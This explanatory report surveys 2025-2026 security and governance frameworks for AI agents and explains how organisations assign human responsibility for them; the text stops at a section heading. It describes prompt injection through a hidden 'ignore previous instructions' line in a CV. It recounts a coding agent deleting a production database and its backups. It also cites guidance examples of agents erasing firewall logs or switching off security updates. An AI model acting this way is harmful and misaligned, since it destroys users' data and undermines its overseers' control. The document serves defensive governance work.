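# AI security frameworks and human responsibility for autonomous systems

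## AI agents, security and human oversight: the basic terms

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and takes actions through tools, with limited human involvement. While a chatbot can draft a reply to a customer who wants a refund, an agent with the right tools can look up the order, pay the refund and close the ticket, and a person may learn of it only afterwards. In 2025 and 2026, governments, standards bodies and industry groups published frameworks for securing agents, most of them guidance rather than law. They all have to deal with the problem that an organisation is accountable for what its agent does, even though often no human chose the particular action.

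In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the research and found no standard definition of the term, even among the companies that build the models. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes a language model directing its own process and use of tools. Users are confused too. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people were unsure what an agent could do and what their own part was, and some misjudged when they had to take over. Buyers therefore learn rather little from the word "agent" on a product, and more from a list of the product's parts.

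### What an agent consists of

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), here called the Singapore framework, lists the core components of an agent. The central component is a model, usually a large language model (LLM), which interprets a request and works out a plan. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier steps or sessions. Tools connect the model to other systems, so it can search a database, write a file, send an email or make a payment; one agent can also call another as a tool. Controls restrict what the agent may see, use or change, check its behaviour, or make it wait for a person. Logs record what it did. IMDA added controls and logs to the list in version 1.5, in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

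Like an agent, a chatbot may have a model, instructions and memory, but it has no way to act, so a person reads its text and decides what to do with it. An agent works in a loop in which the model picks a tool, the software runs it, the result goes back into the model's input, and the model picks the next step. An agent may therefore delete a file by mistake before anyone reads about it, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until somebody relies on it.

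### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. According to IMDA, a wider action-space mainly makes a failure more severe, while more autonomy mainly makes one more likely.

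IMDA illustrates the difference with four versions of a software engineering agent:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Sees lists of files, needs approval to read one, cannot write or go online | Browses the web, reads and changes files, with approval at each step or along a fixed procedure |
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault, cannot write or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and puts features live on its own |

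Down the left-hand column, the agent keeps the same read-only tools but no longer has to wait for approval. Across the top row, a person still controls each step, but the agent can now change files if that person approves a step carelessly.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) draw a sharper distinction between an agent's autonomy and its action-space, the range of actions it can take. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day unsupervised, so it has high autonomy but a very small action-space. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, so nobody has to supervise a more capable model less. That seems right, though action-space is not always easy to define. An agent that operates a computer and browser directly can do nearly anything a person could do at the same computer.

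A permitted action is one that the organisation has authorised the agent to take, with or without approval. An agent's action-space can be wider than its permitted actions. For example, it may be technically able to delete records that nobody authorised it to delete. Least privilege, an old security principle, means giving a person or program only the access its task needs, which narrows this gap.

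For the human side of autonomy, the Singapore framework sets out four levels of involvement:

1. The agent proposes and the human operates. A person reviews and approves every action.
2. The agent and the human collaborate. The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over its work at any time.
3. The agent operates and the human approves. Only critical steps or failures need approval, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount.
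4. The agent operates and the human observes. Nothing waits for approval, though someone may audit the actions afterwards.

The list draws on a five-level scale by Feng and colleagues, which distinguishes a collaborator, who can take over the agent's work, from a consultant, who can pause it and ask for changes but may be unable to take control. IMDA's second level covers both sets of powers.

An approval point is a step at which the agent must wait for a person's decision. The first three levels have approval points, where a human is in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene, but the action does not wait for approval. The fourth level may have a human on the loop or less oversight than that. For example, someone who reads Monday's log on Friday is not on the loop, because it is too late to intervene.

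The first level may be the safest for a small number of actions. However, IMDA considers continuous oversight of everything impractical at scale, and warns that it can cause alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Organisations therefore need a risk threshold, the level of risk at which an action needs more control or approval, or is forbidden.

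### Why agents strain existing security rules

Most security rules are written for either human users or predictable software. A human user has a name, a job and a login, works at human speed, and can explain a decision afterwards. Predictable software does the same thing each time it gets the same input, so engineers can test it in advance. An AI agent has a login and something like a job, but the same prompt can lead it to different actions, partly because the model's output involves chance and partly because the agent's environment changes.

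Permission systems fit agents badly for a related reason. According to IMDA, they typically fix access in advance and tie each identity to one individual, whereas an agent may act for several people with different permissions and need different access from one task to the next. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* makes the more general point that governance designed for human actors does not always carry over to agents. Six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), issued this joint guidance in May 2026. The agencies still insist that AI security belongs within established cyber security practice, and IMDA calls the underlying risks familiar.

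Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, so that the model follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may comply.

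David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat anything entered in the form as data, never as a command. An LLM has no such separation. It predicts what comes next from a single stream of text, which contains both the developer's instructions and the stranger's CV. Marking the untrusted text, or training the model to prioritise the developer's instructions, makes an attack harder. Blocking known phrases helps little, because attackers can reword them. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate the problem. He bases this on how current models work, not on measurements, but his advice to assume that a successful attacker can do whatever the agent's tools allow is hard to fault. Injected text might only make a chatbot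 say something foolish, but it could make an agent that monitors email download malware.

Agents are also fast. In April 2026 a coding agent misread a routine task and deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary. A human on the loop would have had nine seconds to notice, understand and intervene. An early error can also cause later ones. In an example from IMDA, an agent invents an inventory figure, and later steps order far too much or too little based on that figure.

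Some agents delegate parts of a task to sub-agents they create, and operators cannot always see the resulting chain of delegation. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a wrong payment produced by a planning agent, a retrieval agent and an execution agent, each with a narrow job and its own fragment of the log. No single record shows which agent or design choice caused the error. In another scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The log entries are accurate but show a trusted agent doing its ordinary work, so an investigator who relied on them would blame the wrong party.

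The joint agentic guidance sorts these problems into five groups:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, so that a single compromise or mistake reaches further than it should.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up, such as a permission check that runs once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that act in ways nobody intended, whether they misread a request, exploit a loophole in their goal or follow an attacker's prompt.
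- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside components, along which one fault can spread through the whole system.
- Accountability risks arise when people cannot trace what caused an action or who should answer for it.

The groups overlap a good deal. Under behaviour, for example, the agencies describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agent's behaviour is at fault, but so are the permissions that let it change the logs. The five groups therefore work better as a checklist than as a way to assign each incident to a single category.

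### Security and safety

Security is protection from attackers, while safety is protection from harm of any cause, including honest mistakes and faulty machines. The PocketOS deletion happened without an attacker, so a defence designed only to detect intruders would have missed it.

The meanings of safety and security vary between documents, which can mislead readers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, uses "safety" in a narrower sense that covers only physical harm to people or property. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and production lines. Security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information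 systems. Under these definitions, an accidental deletion is a security loss even without an attacker, but it is a safety matter only if it causes physical harm.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by three US bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, distinguishes control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. It uses the term "SI agents", for super intelligence. In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so it is not fundamentally a control incident when an agent obeys a prompt injection. A cybersecurity incident targets an information system, whereas a control incident originates in the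 AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without anyone telling it to. A control incident can also have nothing to do with computer security, for example if an agent moves physical equipment or makes a payment without authority.

The new frameworks cover both security and safety because the two kinds of failure involve the same permissions. If an agent has permission to delete a database, an attacker could exploit it, or the agent could delete the database through a misunderstanding. Removing the permission prevents both. Each kind of failure can also lead to the other. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's running time, which might switch off security updates to avoid restarts and so leave the system open to attack. CISA and its partners list physical hazards among the possible results of tampering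 with AI in industrial systems. The joint agentic guidance therefore recommends analysing safety and security together using System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for dangerous interactions across a whole system rather than for one broken part.

### A water utility and its agent

The water utility in this example and all its figures are invented to show how the terms fit together. The utility is a deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system rather than the one that built it. Its agent takes 1,000 actions a day. In 700 of these it reads records or answers tickets, in 250 it changes office computers, for instance by installing updates or resetting accounts, and in 50 it proposes new pump settings.

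The first two kinds of action stay on the office network, but the third can affect operational technology. CISA and its co-authors describe an industrial site in layers, with sensors and equipment at the bottom, control systems above them and business networks at the top. LLMs typically work in the business layers, sometimes on data exported from the layers below, and so does the utility's agent. It proposes a pump setting, and an operator decides whether to apply it. If a script applied each proposal automatically, the agent would be running the pumps, even if the utility still described its output as proposals.

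Pump proposals make up only 5% of the day's actions but carry most of the physical danger. The 700 routine actions also carry risk, because tickets contain text that other people wrote, which makes them the obvious route for a prompt injection. If the same agent handles tickets, office computers and pump proposals, an instruction hidden in a ticket could affect the other two. The utility can't simply have someone check every action, because at one minute each that would take nearly 17 hours a day.

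Switching the agent off also takes planning. The utility needs a fallback, which is the conventional automation or person that takes over when the AI is stopped or fails. It also needs to know each system's safe state, a condition in which staff can leave the system without it causing harm. This state is not necessarily "off". A ticket queue can wait until morning, but a stopped pump may leave a district without water.

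Before the agent starts work, the utility's managers have to decide who is responsible for what it does, which actions it may take, and how much risk they will accept from each. They also have to decide when a person must approve an action and how people take back control when something goes wrong.

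## Which frameworks apply and how binding each is

Of the main frameworks for AI agents, only the European Union's AI Act is a law, and its duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027. The others are voluntary unless a contract, buyer or regulator makes them compulsory. Some of these set requirements that an outsider can check, and others only give advice.

### What an auditor can demand

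An auditor may well ask who checks that the water utility's agent still needs its access to office computers. How firmly the auditor can insist on an answer depends on the kind of document the question is based on.

A law creates duties whether or not the organisation agreed to them. If a legal duty covers the agent's access, the auditor or a public authority can demand proof that the utility meets it, and the authority can impose a penalty if there is none.

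ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a voluntary standard for AI management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews for AI. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard's requirements. If the utility seeks a certificate, the auditor can demand records showing that it follows its own procedure for reviewing access. The certificate is weak evidence that a particular agent is secure, and it covers only the activities in its stated scope, so a buyer should read the scope first.

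A control catalogue lists safeguards that an organization can choose to adopt. The best known is Special Publication (SP) 800-53 from the US standards institute NIST. Its account management control calls for regular reviews but leaves the organization to set the interval. If the utility adopts that control and chooses a monthly interval, the auditor can ask for last month's review, whereas if the utility never adopted it, the auditor can only ask why.

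Official advice doesn't set a pass-or-fail standard, but an auditor can ask whether managers read it, which parts they followed and why they left out the rest.

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project released in December 2025, lists threats including goal hijacking, tool misuse and the abuse of identities and privileges. An auditor can ask whether the utility tested its agent against each threat. But the list doesn't define how much protection is enough, so a vendor's claim to be "compliant with the OWASP Top 10" means very little.

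### Official advice on agents and industrial systems

NSA (2026) announced the six agencies' joint agentic guidance on 30 April, so it may be dated either April or May. It covers an agent's design, development, third-party components, deployment and daily operation. The NSA describes it as a guide to agentic AI within critical infrastructure, including defence, but encourages any organisation that uses agentic services to review it. The guidance is not legally binding, but a company that ignored it and then suffered a foreseeable breach would have to explain why it disregarded advice from the security agencies of five governments.

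The operational technology guidance dates from 3 December 2025. NSA (2025) sums up its four principles as understanding AI, considering its use in the industrial setting, setting up governance and assurance, and building safety and security into the systems. The guidance is also advisory, and it is addressed to the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It covers all kinds of AI, including agents and simple models that predict pump failures. It is probably more important for a utility than the joint agentic guidance, which has less to do with physical equipment.

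Of the frameworks, Singapore's deals most directly with businesses deploying agents. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, launched it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to her ministry's release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), it is for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether built in-house or bought. Its four parts cover limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, technical controls, and the responsibility of end users.

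The ministry calls the framework "a living document", and it changed within four months. The law firm Baker McKenzie dates the update, version 1.5, to 20 May 2026. The update adds components and case studies, and it separates the responsibilities of platform providers from those of companies that build applications on their platforms. It also gives more advice on systems with several agents, automation bias and the loss of manual skills. The framework is voluntary, and following it is no defence in itself because existing Singapore law applies either way.

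### The UK code and the European standard

In January 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. The code has 13 principles, which run from secure design to the disposal of old models and data. It addresses the developers of AI systems, the organisations that operate them and the people who control their data. It covers AI systems generally, including agents, although the department did not write it specifically for them.

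The code is voluntary, but the UK government always meant to turn it into an international standard. The government took it to ETSI, a European standards organisation whose members include companies and governments from around the world. ETSI issued a technical specification in spring 2025 and then a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. The standard keeps the 13 principles and divides them into provisions that an assessor can check one at a time.

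Many of these provisions use the word "shall", which marks what an organisation must do if it claims to conform to the standard. Nobody has to make that claim, so the wording does not make the standard law. A European Standard remains voluntary even though national standards bodies across Europe adopt it as their own.

Following EN 304 223 also does not automatically show compliance with the EU AI Act. The Act gives companies that follow a harmonised standard a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. This applies only if the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal for that purpose. A vendor who offers EN 304 223 as proof of compliance with the Act should be able to point to its entry in the Journal.

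### NIST's work on agents is mostly unfinished

NIST has produced more of these documents than any other body, but it is not a regulator and cannot fine anyone. Its newer publications use the term "SI" because President Trump ordered federal departments on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The lawyer Jennifer Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay as they are for now. The "SI agents" in a recent NIST document can therefore be ordinary AI agents.

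NIST released the finished AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that designs, builds or uses AI. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It predates most of today's agents and contains little about them. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the institute last changed in September 2026, still lists the framework, along with a concept note for a critical infrastructure version. The note only announces a plan, so it contains nothing yet that the utility could follow.

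*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, or IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes an organisation should achieve, such as controlling who has access to what, and a profile adapts that list to a particular community or technology. The Cyber AI Profile came out as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and was open for comment until 30 January 2026. It received more than 1,400 comments, and many commenters wanted more on AI agents.

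NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), which the institute wrote for a working session on 5 May, offers three ways to meet that demand:

1. Add a separate section on the security of agents.
2. Discuss agents throughout, under every outcome in the Profile.
3. Add considerations and examples about agents only to those outcomes where agents make a real difference.

NIST prefers the third. It argues that organisations would find a separate section harder to apply along with the rest of the Profile, and that discussing agents everywhere would give them too much weight relative to other AI. This is reasonable for a document about AI in general, but someone responsible for one agent will have to gather the relevant passages from all over the Profile. The essay lists topics those passages may cover under each of the Cybersecurity Framework's six functions, from separate identities for agents to tests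 before an agent resumes work after an incident.

NIST planned to release the next version in 2026, but that will still be an initial public draft, open for comment. An organisation can learn from it but should not promise a customer that it complies with a text NIST expects to change.

The control overlays are further behind. An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to one technology. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, its writers can select and modify controls, add guidance and set values such as the interval between account reviews. An overlay for agents could therefore give auditors fairly precise requirements to check. NIST proposed five overlays in an August 2025 concept paper, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. It recently renamed the project. As of its October 2026 update, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*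 page has the concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents, so a vendor who claims to meet "the NIST overlay for agents" is referring to a document that does not exist yet.

In January and February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes as support for industry-led technical standards and open protocols. Around the same time, the centre asked the public how to secure agents and planned listening sessions on barriers to adoption, while another part of NIST published a concept paper on agents' identities and permissions. This work does not set any requirements that organisations must comply with.

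NIST has released several more documents on agents and AI security since May:

- In October, NIST, NSA and CISA issued their ten key practices for incidents, which run from preparation to reporting. They are voluntary, and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to deployers.
- On 27 October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued a NIST blog series on how to identify agents and decide what they may access.
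- On 2 November, NIST published a report on a May workshop about AI incidents that drew more than 400 people. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing it, lists an update of the institute's general incident guidelines, SP 800-61, among the areas for future work.
- On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI, with a focus on agents and a new index of attacks on them. Comments close on 18 December.

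None of the four creates a duty, but the taxonomy may be the most useful to ordinary deployers because it would give buyers, vendors and testers shared names for attacks.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply from different dates. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act applies to companies around the world. It covers providers, the companies that develop an AI system or put their own name on it, if they sell in the EU, wherever they are based. It also covers deployers located in the EU, and it can cover providers and deployers elsewhere if people in the EU use the system's output.

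Most of the Act's demanding rules apply to two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Under Annex I, an AI system is high-risk if it is either the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product needs an outside assessment.

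Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation, design the systems for logging and human oversight, and have them assessed before sale. Deployers have fewer duties, including following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, and keeping its logs.

These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The legislators cited delays in technical standards and national preparations. Many compliance guides from before July 2026 still give the old dates.

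The delay leaves some rules in place. Providers and deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but they need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. National market surveillance authorities, which check products and AI systems on sale, gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), enforcement can start in practice only once each country has set up its authority.

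A further concession covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before their group's date. The duties apply to them only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The concession is hard to apply to agents because they change often. A minor update to an agent's instructions is probably not a significant change in design, while adding tools that let it operate equipment probably is. Replacing the underlying model falls somewhere in between. A deployer that relies on the concession should record what changed and when.

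#### When an agent counts as a safety component

Annex III covers AI used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity only when it serves as a safety component in managing and operating the service. The main legal question for a water utility is therefore what counts as a safety component.

The 2026 amendments narrow the term "safety component" to exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or similar purposes. But a system still counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. So even if the utility calls its agent an efficiency tool, it has to work out what could happen if the agent proposed a dangerous pump setting.

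An operator approves each proposal before anything moves, so the utility might argue that a faulty proposal would not itself create danger. The amended definition does not mention human approval, which leaves this argument open, but it would be weaker if operators approved nearly every proposal. A provider can claim a separate exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but it must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, and authorities can ask to see it. The utility should also document its reasoning if it relies on operator approval.

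The legislators moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. They told the European Commission to write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A company that puts an agent in control of a factory robot will have to follow both the Act and machinery law.

The regulation also mentions agentic AI by name, in a list of codes that shows which technologies an assessment body is competent to examine. This code creates no duties for agents. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, as with any other AI system.

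### How voluntary guidance gains force

The most direct way to make a voluntary standard binding is to write it into a contract. If the utility's contract requires its vendor to conform to EN 304 223 and supply evidence every year, the vendor would be in breach if it failed to conform, even though the standard is still voluntary for everyone else. The clause has to be specific, because a promise to "follow best practice" gives an auditor almost nothing to check. It should also name a version. If a contract from February 2026 refers only to the Singapore framework, the parties could dispute whether the May changes apply.

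Buyers can also require a framework before they sign a contract. If a large buyer refuses bids from suppliers without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, suppliers that want the business will get one. Governments do this on a large scale. US federal agencies must apply controls from SP 800-53 to their own information systems, and they pass many of those requirements on to the contractors that run systems for them, so the catalogue is hardly optional for those contractors. If NIST finishes its overlays for agents, they could become binding on some companies in the same way.

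Regulators can also treat voluntary guidance as a measure of reasonable care. Pillsbury expects NIST's work on agents to influence procurement rules and possibly supervision in regulated sectors such as finance. KPMG (2026), a consultancy, suggests that regulators might use the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark of diligence. These are forecasts from firms that sell compliance advice, but past practice makes them plausible. Pillsbury notes that many organisations already build their AI governance around the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary.

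Legislatures sometimes refer to guidance in the law, as the EU does with harmonised standards. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 does this more narrowly. A company can avoid liability for a violation it finds through its own internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar recognised framework. The profile remains voluntary, but a company that ignores it gives up a possible defence.

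Official advice can also matter after an accident, when a court or an insurer asks what a careful organisation would have done. Guidance from 2026 has had little time to appear in judgments, so it is unclear how much weight it will carry. An organisation that departs from official advice should record its reasons at the time.

### Choosing among the frameworks

The choice depends on location, sector, physical effects and role. An organisation can work through it in this order:

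1. **Location.** List where the organisation is based, where it sells or uses the agent, and where people use the output. If any of these is in the EU, check the AI Act first. Elsewhere, look for local AI law, then for guidance from the national authorities.
2. **Sector.** Ask the sector's regulator which standards it expects. Existing rules on water, finance, health or personal data apply to an agent even if they never mention AI. A US federal agency or its contractor will probably have to start from SP 800-53.
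3. **Physical effects.** If the agent can change physical equipment, or can influence someone who does, add the operational technology guidance. In the EU, also decide whether the agent is a safety component.
4. **Role.** A developer or vendor should look at EN 304 223 and, in the EU, at the duties of providers. A deployer should start with the joint agentic guidance or the Singapore framework. One company can have more than one role.
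5. **Contracts.** Search contracts, tenders and insurance policies for frameworks the organisation has already promised to follow. Treat those as binding.
6. **A short list.** Choose one main framework for daily work and one list of threats for testing. Record the version of each, the reason for choosing it and a date to check for updates.

Roles can change in the fourth step without anyone noticing. Under the AI Act, a deployer becomes the provider if it changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A utility that buys a general office agent and connects it to safety controls could therefore take on the provider's duties. The original vendor must then help with documentation and access, unless it clearly specified that customers were not to turn its product into a high-risk system. Buyers should check for that exclusion before they connect a product to safety controls.

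The last step is included because the frameworks overlap so much that a team following all of them would spend much of its time matching one list of controls to another. For the invented utility, the operational technology guidance and the joint agentic guidance make a sensible core, with the OWASP list for testing. If the utility is in the EU, the AI Act takes priority over all three.

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

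| Framework | Issuer and date | Written for | Status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Union, 2024, amended July 2026 | Providers and deployers, among others | In force; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Law |
| Joint agentic guidance | Six cyber agencies of five countries, April/May 2026 | Organisations that build or use agents, especially in critical infrastructure | Published | Advice |
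| Operational technology guidance | CISA and eight other agencies, December 2025 | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Published | Advice |
| Singapore framework | IMDA, January 2026 | Organisations deploying agents | Version 1.5, May 2026; open to revision | Advice |
| UK Code of Practice | UK government, January 2025 | Developers, operators and data custodians | Published; basis of the ETSI standard | Voluntary code |
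| ETSI EN 304 223 | ETSI, announced January 2026 | Much the same groups as the UK code | Published | Voluntary standard; binding if a contract requires it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, December 2023 | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Published | Voluntary; certifiable |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, January 2023 | Any organisation involved with AI | Published; critical infrastructure version at concept stage | Voluntary |
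| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | NIST, December 2025 | Organisations managing AI and cyber security | Draft under revision | None as a draft; voluntary when final |
| Control overlays for agents | NIST, proposed August 2025 | Organisations using SP 800-53 | No agent draft on the October project page | None yet |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST, early 2026 | Industry and standards bodies | Under way | None; a programme of work |
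| Key practices for incidents | NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Mainly developers and evaluators of highly capable agents | Version 1.0 | Voluntary |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP, December 2025 | Developers and security teams | Published | None; a list of threats |

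## Naming the people responsible

An organisation that has chosen its frameworks still needs people to carry them out. An agent cannot pay compensation or answer a regulator's questions, and a policy that makes "the business" responsible lets everyone assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem. For most agents, at least six decisions need a named owner:

1. approving the use, which means deciding that an agent should do this job at all
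2. setting limits on its tools, data and permitted actions
3. accepting the risk that remains once the controls are in place
4. approving individual actions at the agent's approval points
5. stopping the system
6. reporting incidents, inside the organisation and outside it

Owners can delegate the work but remain accountable for the decision. An owner can be listed by job title if staff can find out at any hour who holds that job. One person may own several decisions, but whoever benefits from launching the agent quickly should not also accept its remaining risk. None of the main frameworks assigns all six decisions to particular people, so an organisation has to put the list together itself.

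### How the frameworks divide the work

In the Singapore framework, IMDA splits the work among four internal groups:

- Key decision makers, such as board members, executives and department heads, set the goals, the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the process for escalating problems.
- Product teams design, build, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it.
- Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections, look for weaknesses with simulated attacks and respond to incidents.
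- Users follow the usage policy, attend training and promptly report faults.

IMDA offers this only as an illustration, because organisations differ in structure. It makes clear who approves the use and sets the main limits. It also tells organisations to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable, but doesn't assign that judgment to any group. Leaders are the obvious choice, since they can pay for more controls or cancel the project. IMDA also doesn't specify who may stop the agent or who tells a customer or regulator about an incident.

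A case study in the framework describes a system with a more definite owner. PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, built a system of three agents that draft research and analysis sections for internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the system meets a real business need, and remains accountable for its responsible use and for ensuring human oversight. The technology risk team assesses the risks and advises on access rights and data sources. The firm's AI Factory builds and maintains the system, and monitors the underlying model for changes so that users don't have to. Subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

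In PwC's arrangement, the risk team advises and the use case owner stays accountable. This is useful because neither can assume that the other made the decision. But the system only writes drafts, which have no effect until a person uses them. An agent that changes computers or pays invoices also needs someone who can stop it quickly, a role that the PwC case does not cover.

ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, and separately to assign responsibility for errors and harm. The person who accepts a risk should probably also be responsible for any resulting errors or harm, because a manager has little reason to be careful if someone else takes the blame. The agencies also want the people who design or operate the system, never the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval.

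As one prerequisite, the agencies advise organisations to include only components that the owner fully understands and whose risks the owner accepts. This is hard to take literally, because nobody fully understands a large language model, and the agencies themselves describe agents' decisions as opaque. A more realistic test is whether the owner can explain what the agent can do and how bad the worst outcome would be.

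For industrial sites, CISA and its co-authors ask for commitment from senior leaders, including the chief executive and the chief information security officer. They also want to involve specialists in operational technology, IT and AI, the cybersecurity team, and any vendors needed for oversight. They argue that clear roles prevent confusion after a safety incident over who was responsible. They also say that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. For the utility, this means an engineer should own the limits on pump proposals, even if IT runs the agent, because the IT department knows little about pumps.

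The *Code of practice for the cyber security of AI*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), deals more with equipping people than with naming them. Its Principle 4 is "Enable human responsibility for AI systems", and ETSI kept the principle under the same title. Under this principle, developers and system operators should build in the means for human oversight, make outputs easy for the responsible person to assess, and tell users which uses are prohibited. The law firm Stevens & Bolton sums this up as explainable decisions and users who understand their responsibilities.

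Most of Principle 4 uses "should", but one provision uses "shall". That provision requires the developer or operator to build, verify and maintain technical measures that make human oversight work if the organisation counts that oversight as a risk control. A utility that lists "an operator approves every pump setting" as a safeguard would have to show that the operator has the information and controls to do it.

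According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), the code requires both developers and operators to communicate threats they have not resolved, but only operators must choose controls that fit the organisation's risk tolerance. A developer can therefore disclose a known weakness without fixing it, and the operator must then decide whether to accept the risk.

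### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Article 26 of the EU AI Act makes part of this a legal requirement for deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest. A deployer must assign human oversight to natural persons, so a second AI agent cannot fill the role. Those persons must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and the deployer must give them the necessary support.

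The article does not define competence, authority or support, so a deployer has to work out what they mean for each job. For a pump operator, competence would include knowing which settings could burst a main and how the agent tends to fail. Authority must at least include the power to reject an output or stop using the system, so an operator who needs a manager's permission to reject a proposal lacks it. Support presumably covers time, staffing and access to experts, which an organisation under pressure cuts first.

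The overseer also depends on the provider, because training cannot make up for a system that lacks the functions oversight requires. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and interrupt it.

Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and to inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the authority. The provider normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, but only two if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, which leaves little time to settle who is responsible for reporting. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it must report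 the incident itself.

### What a contract can and cannot transfer

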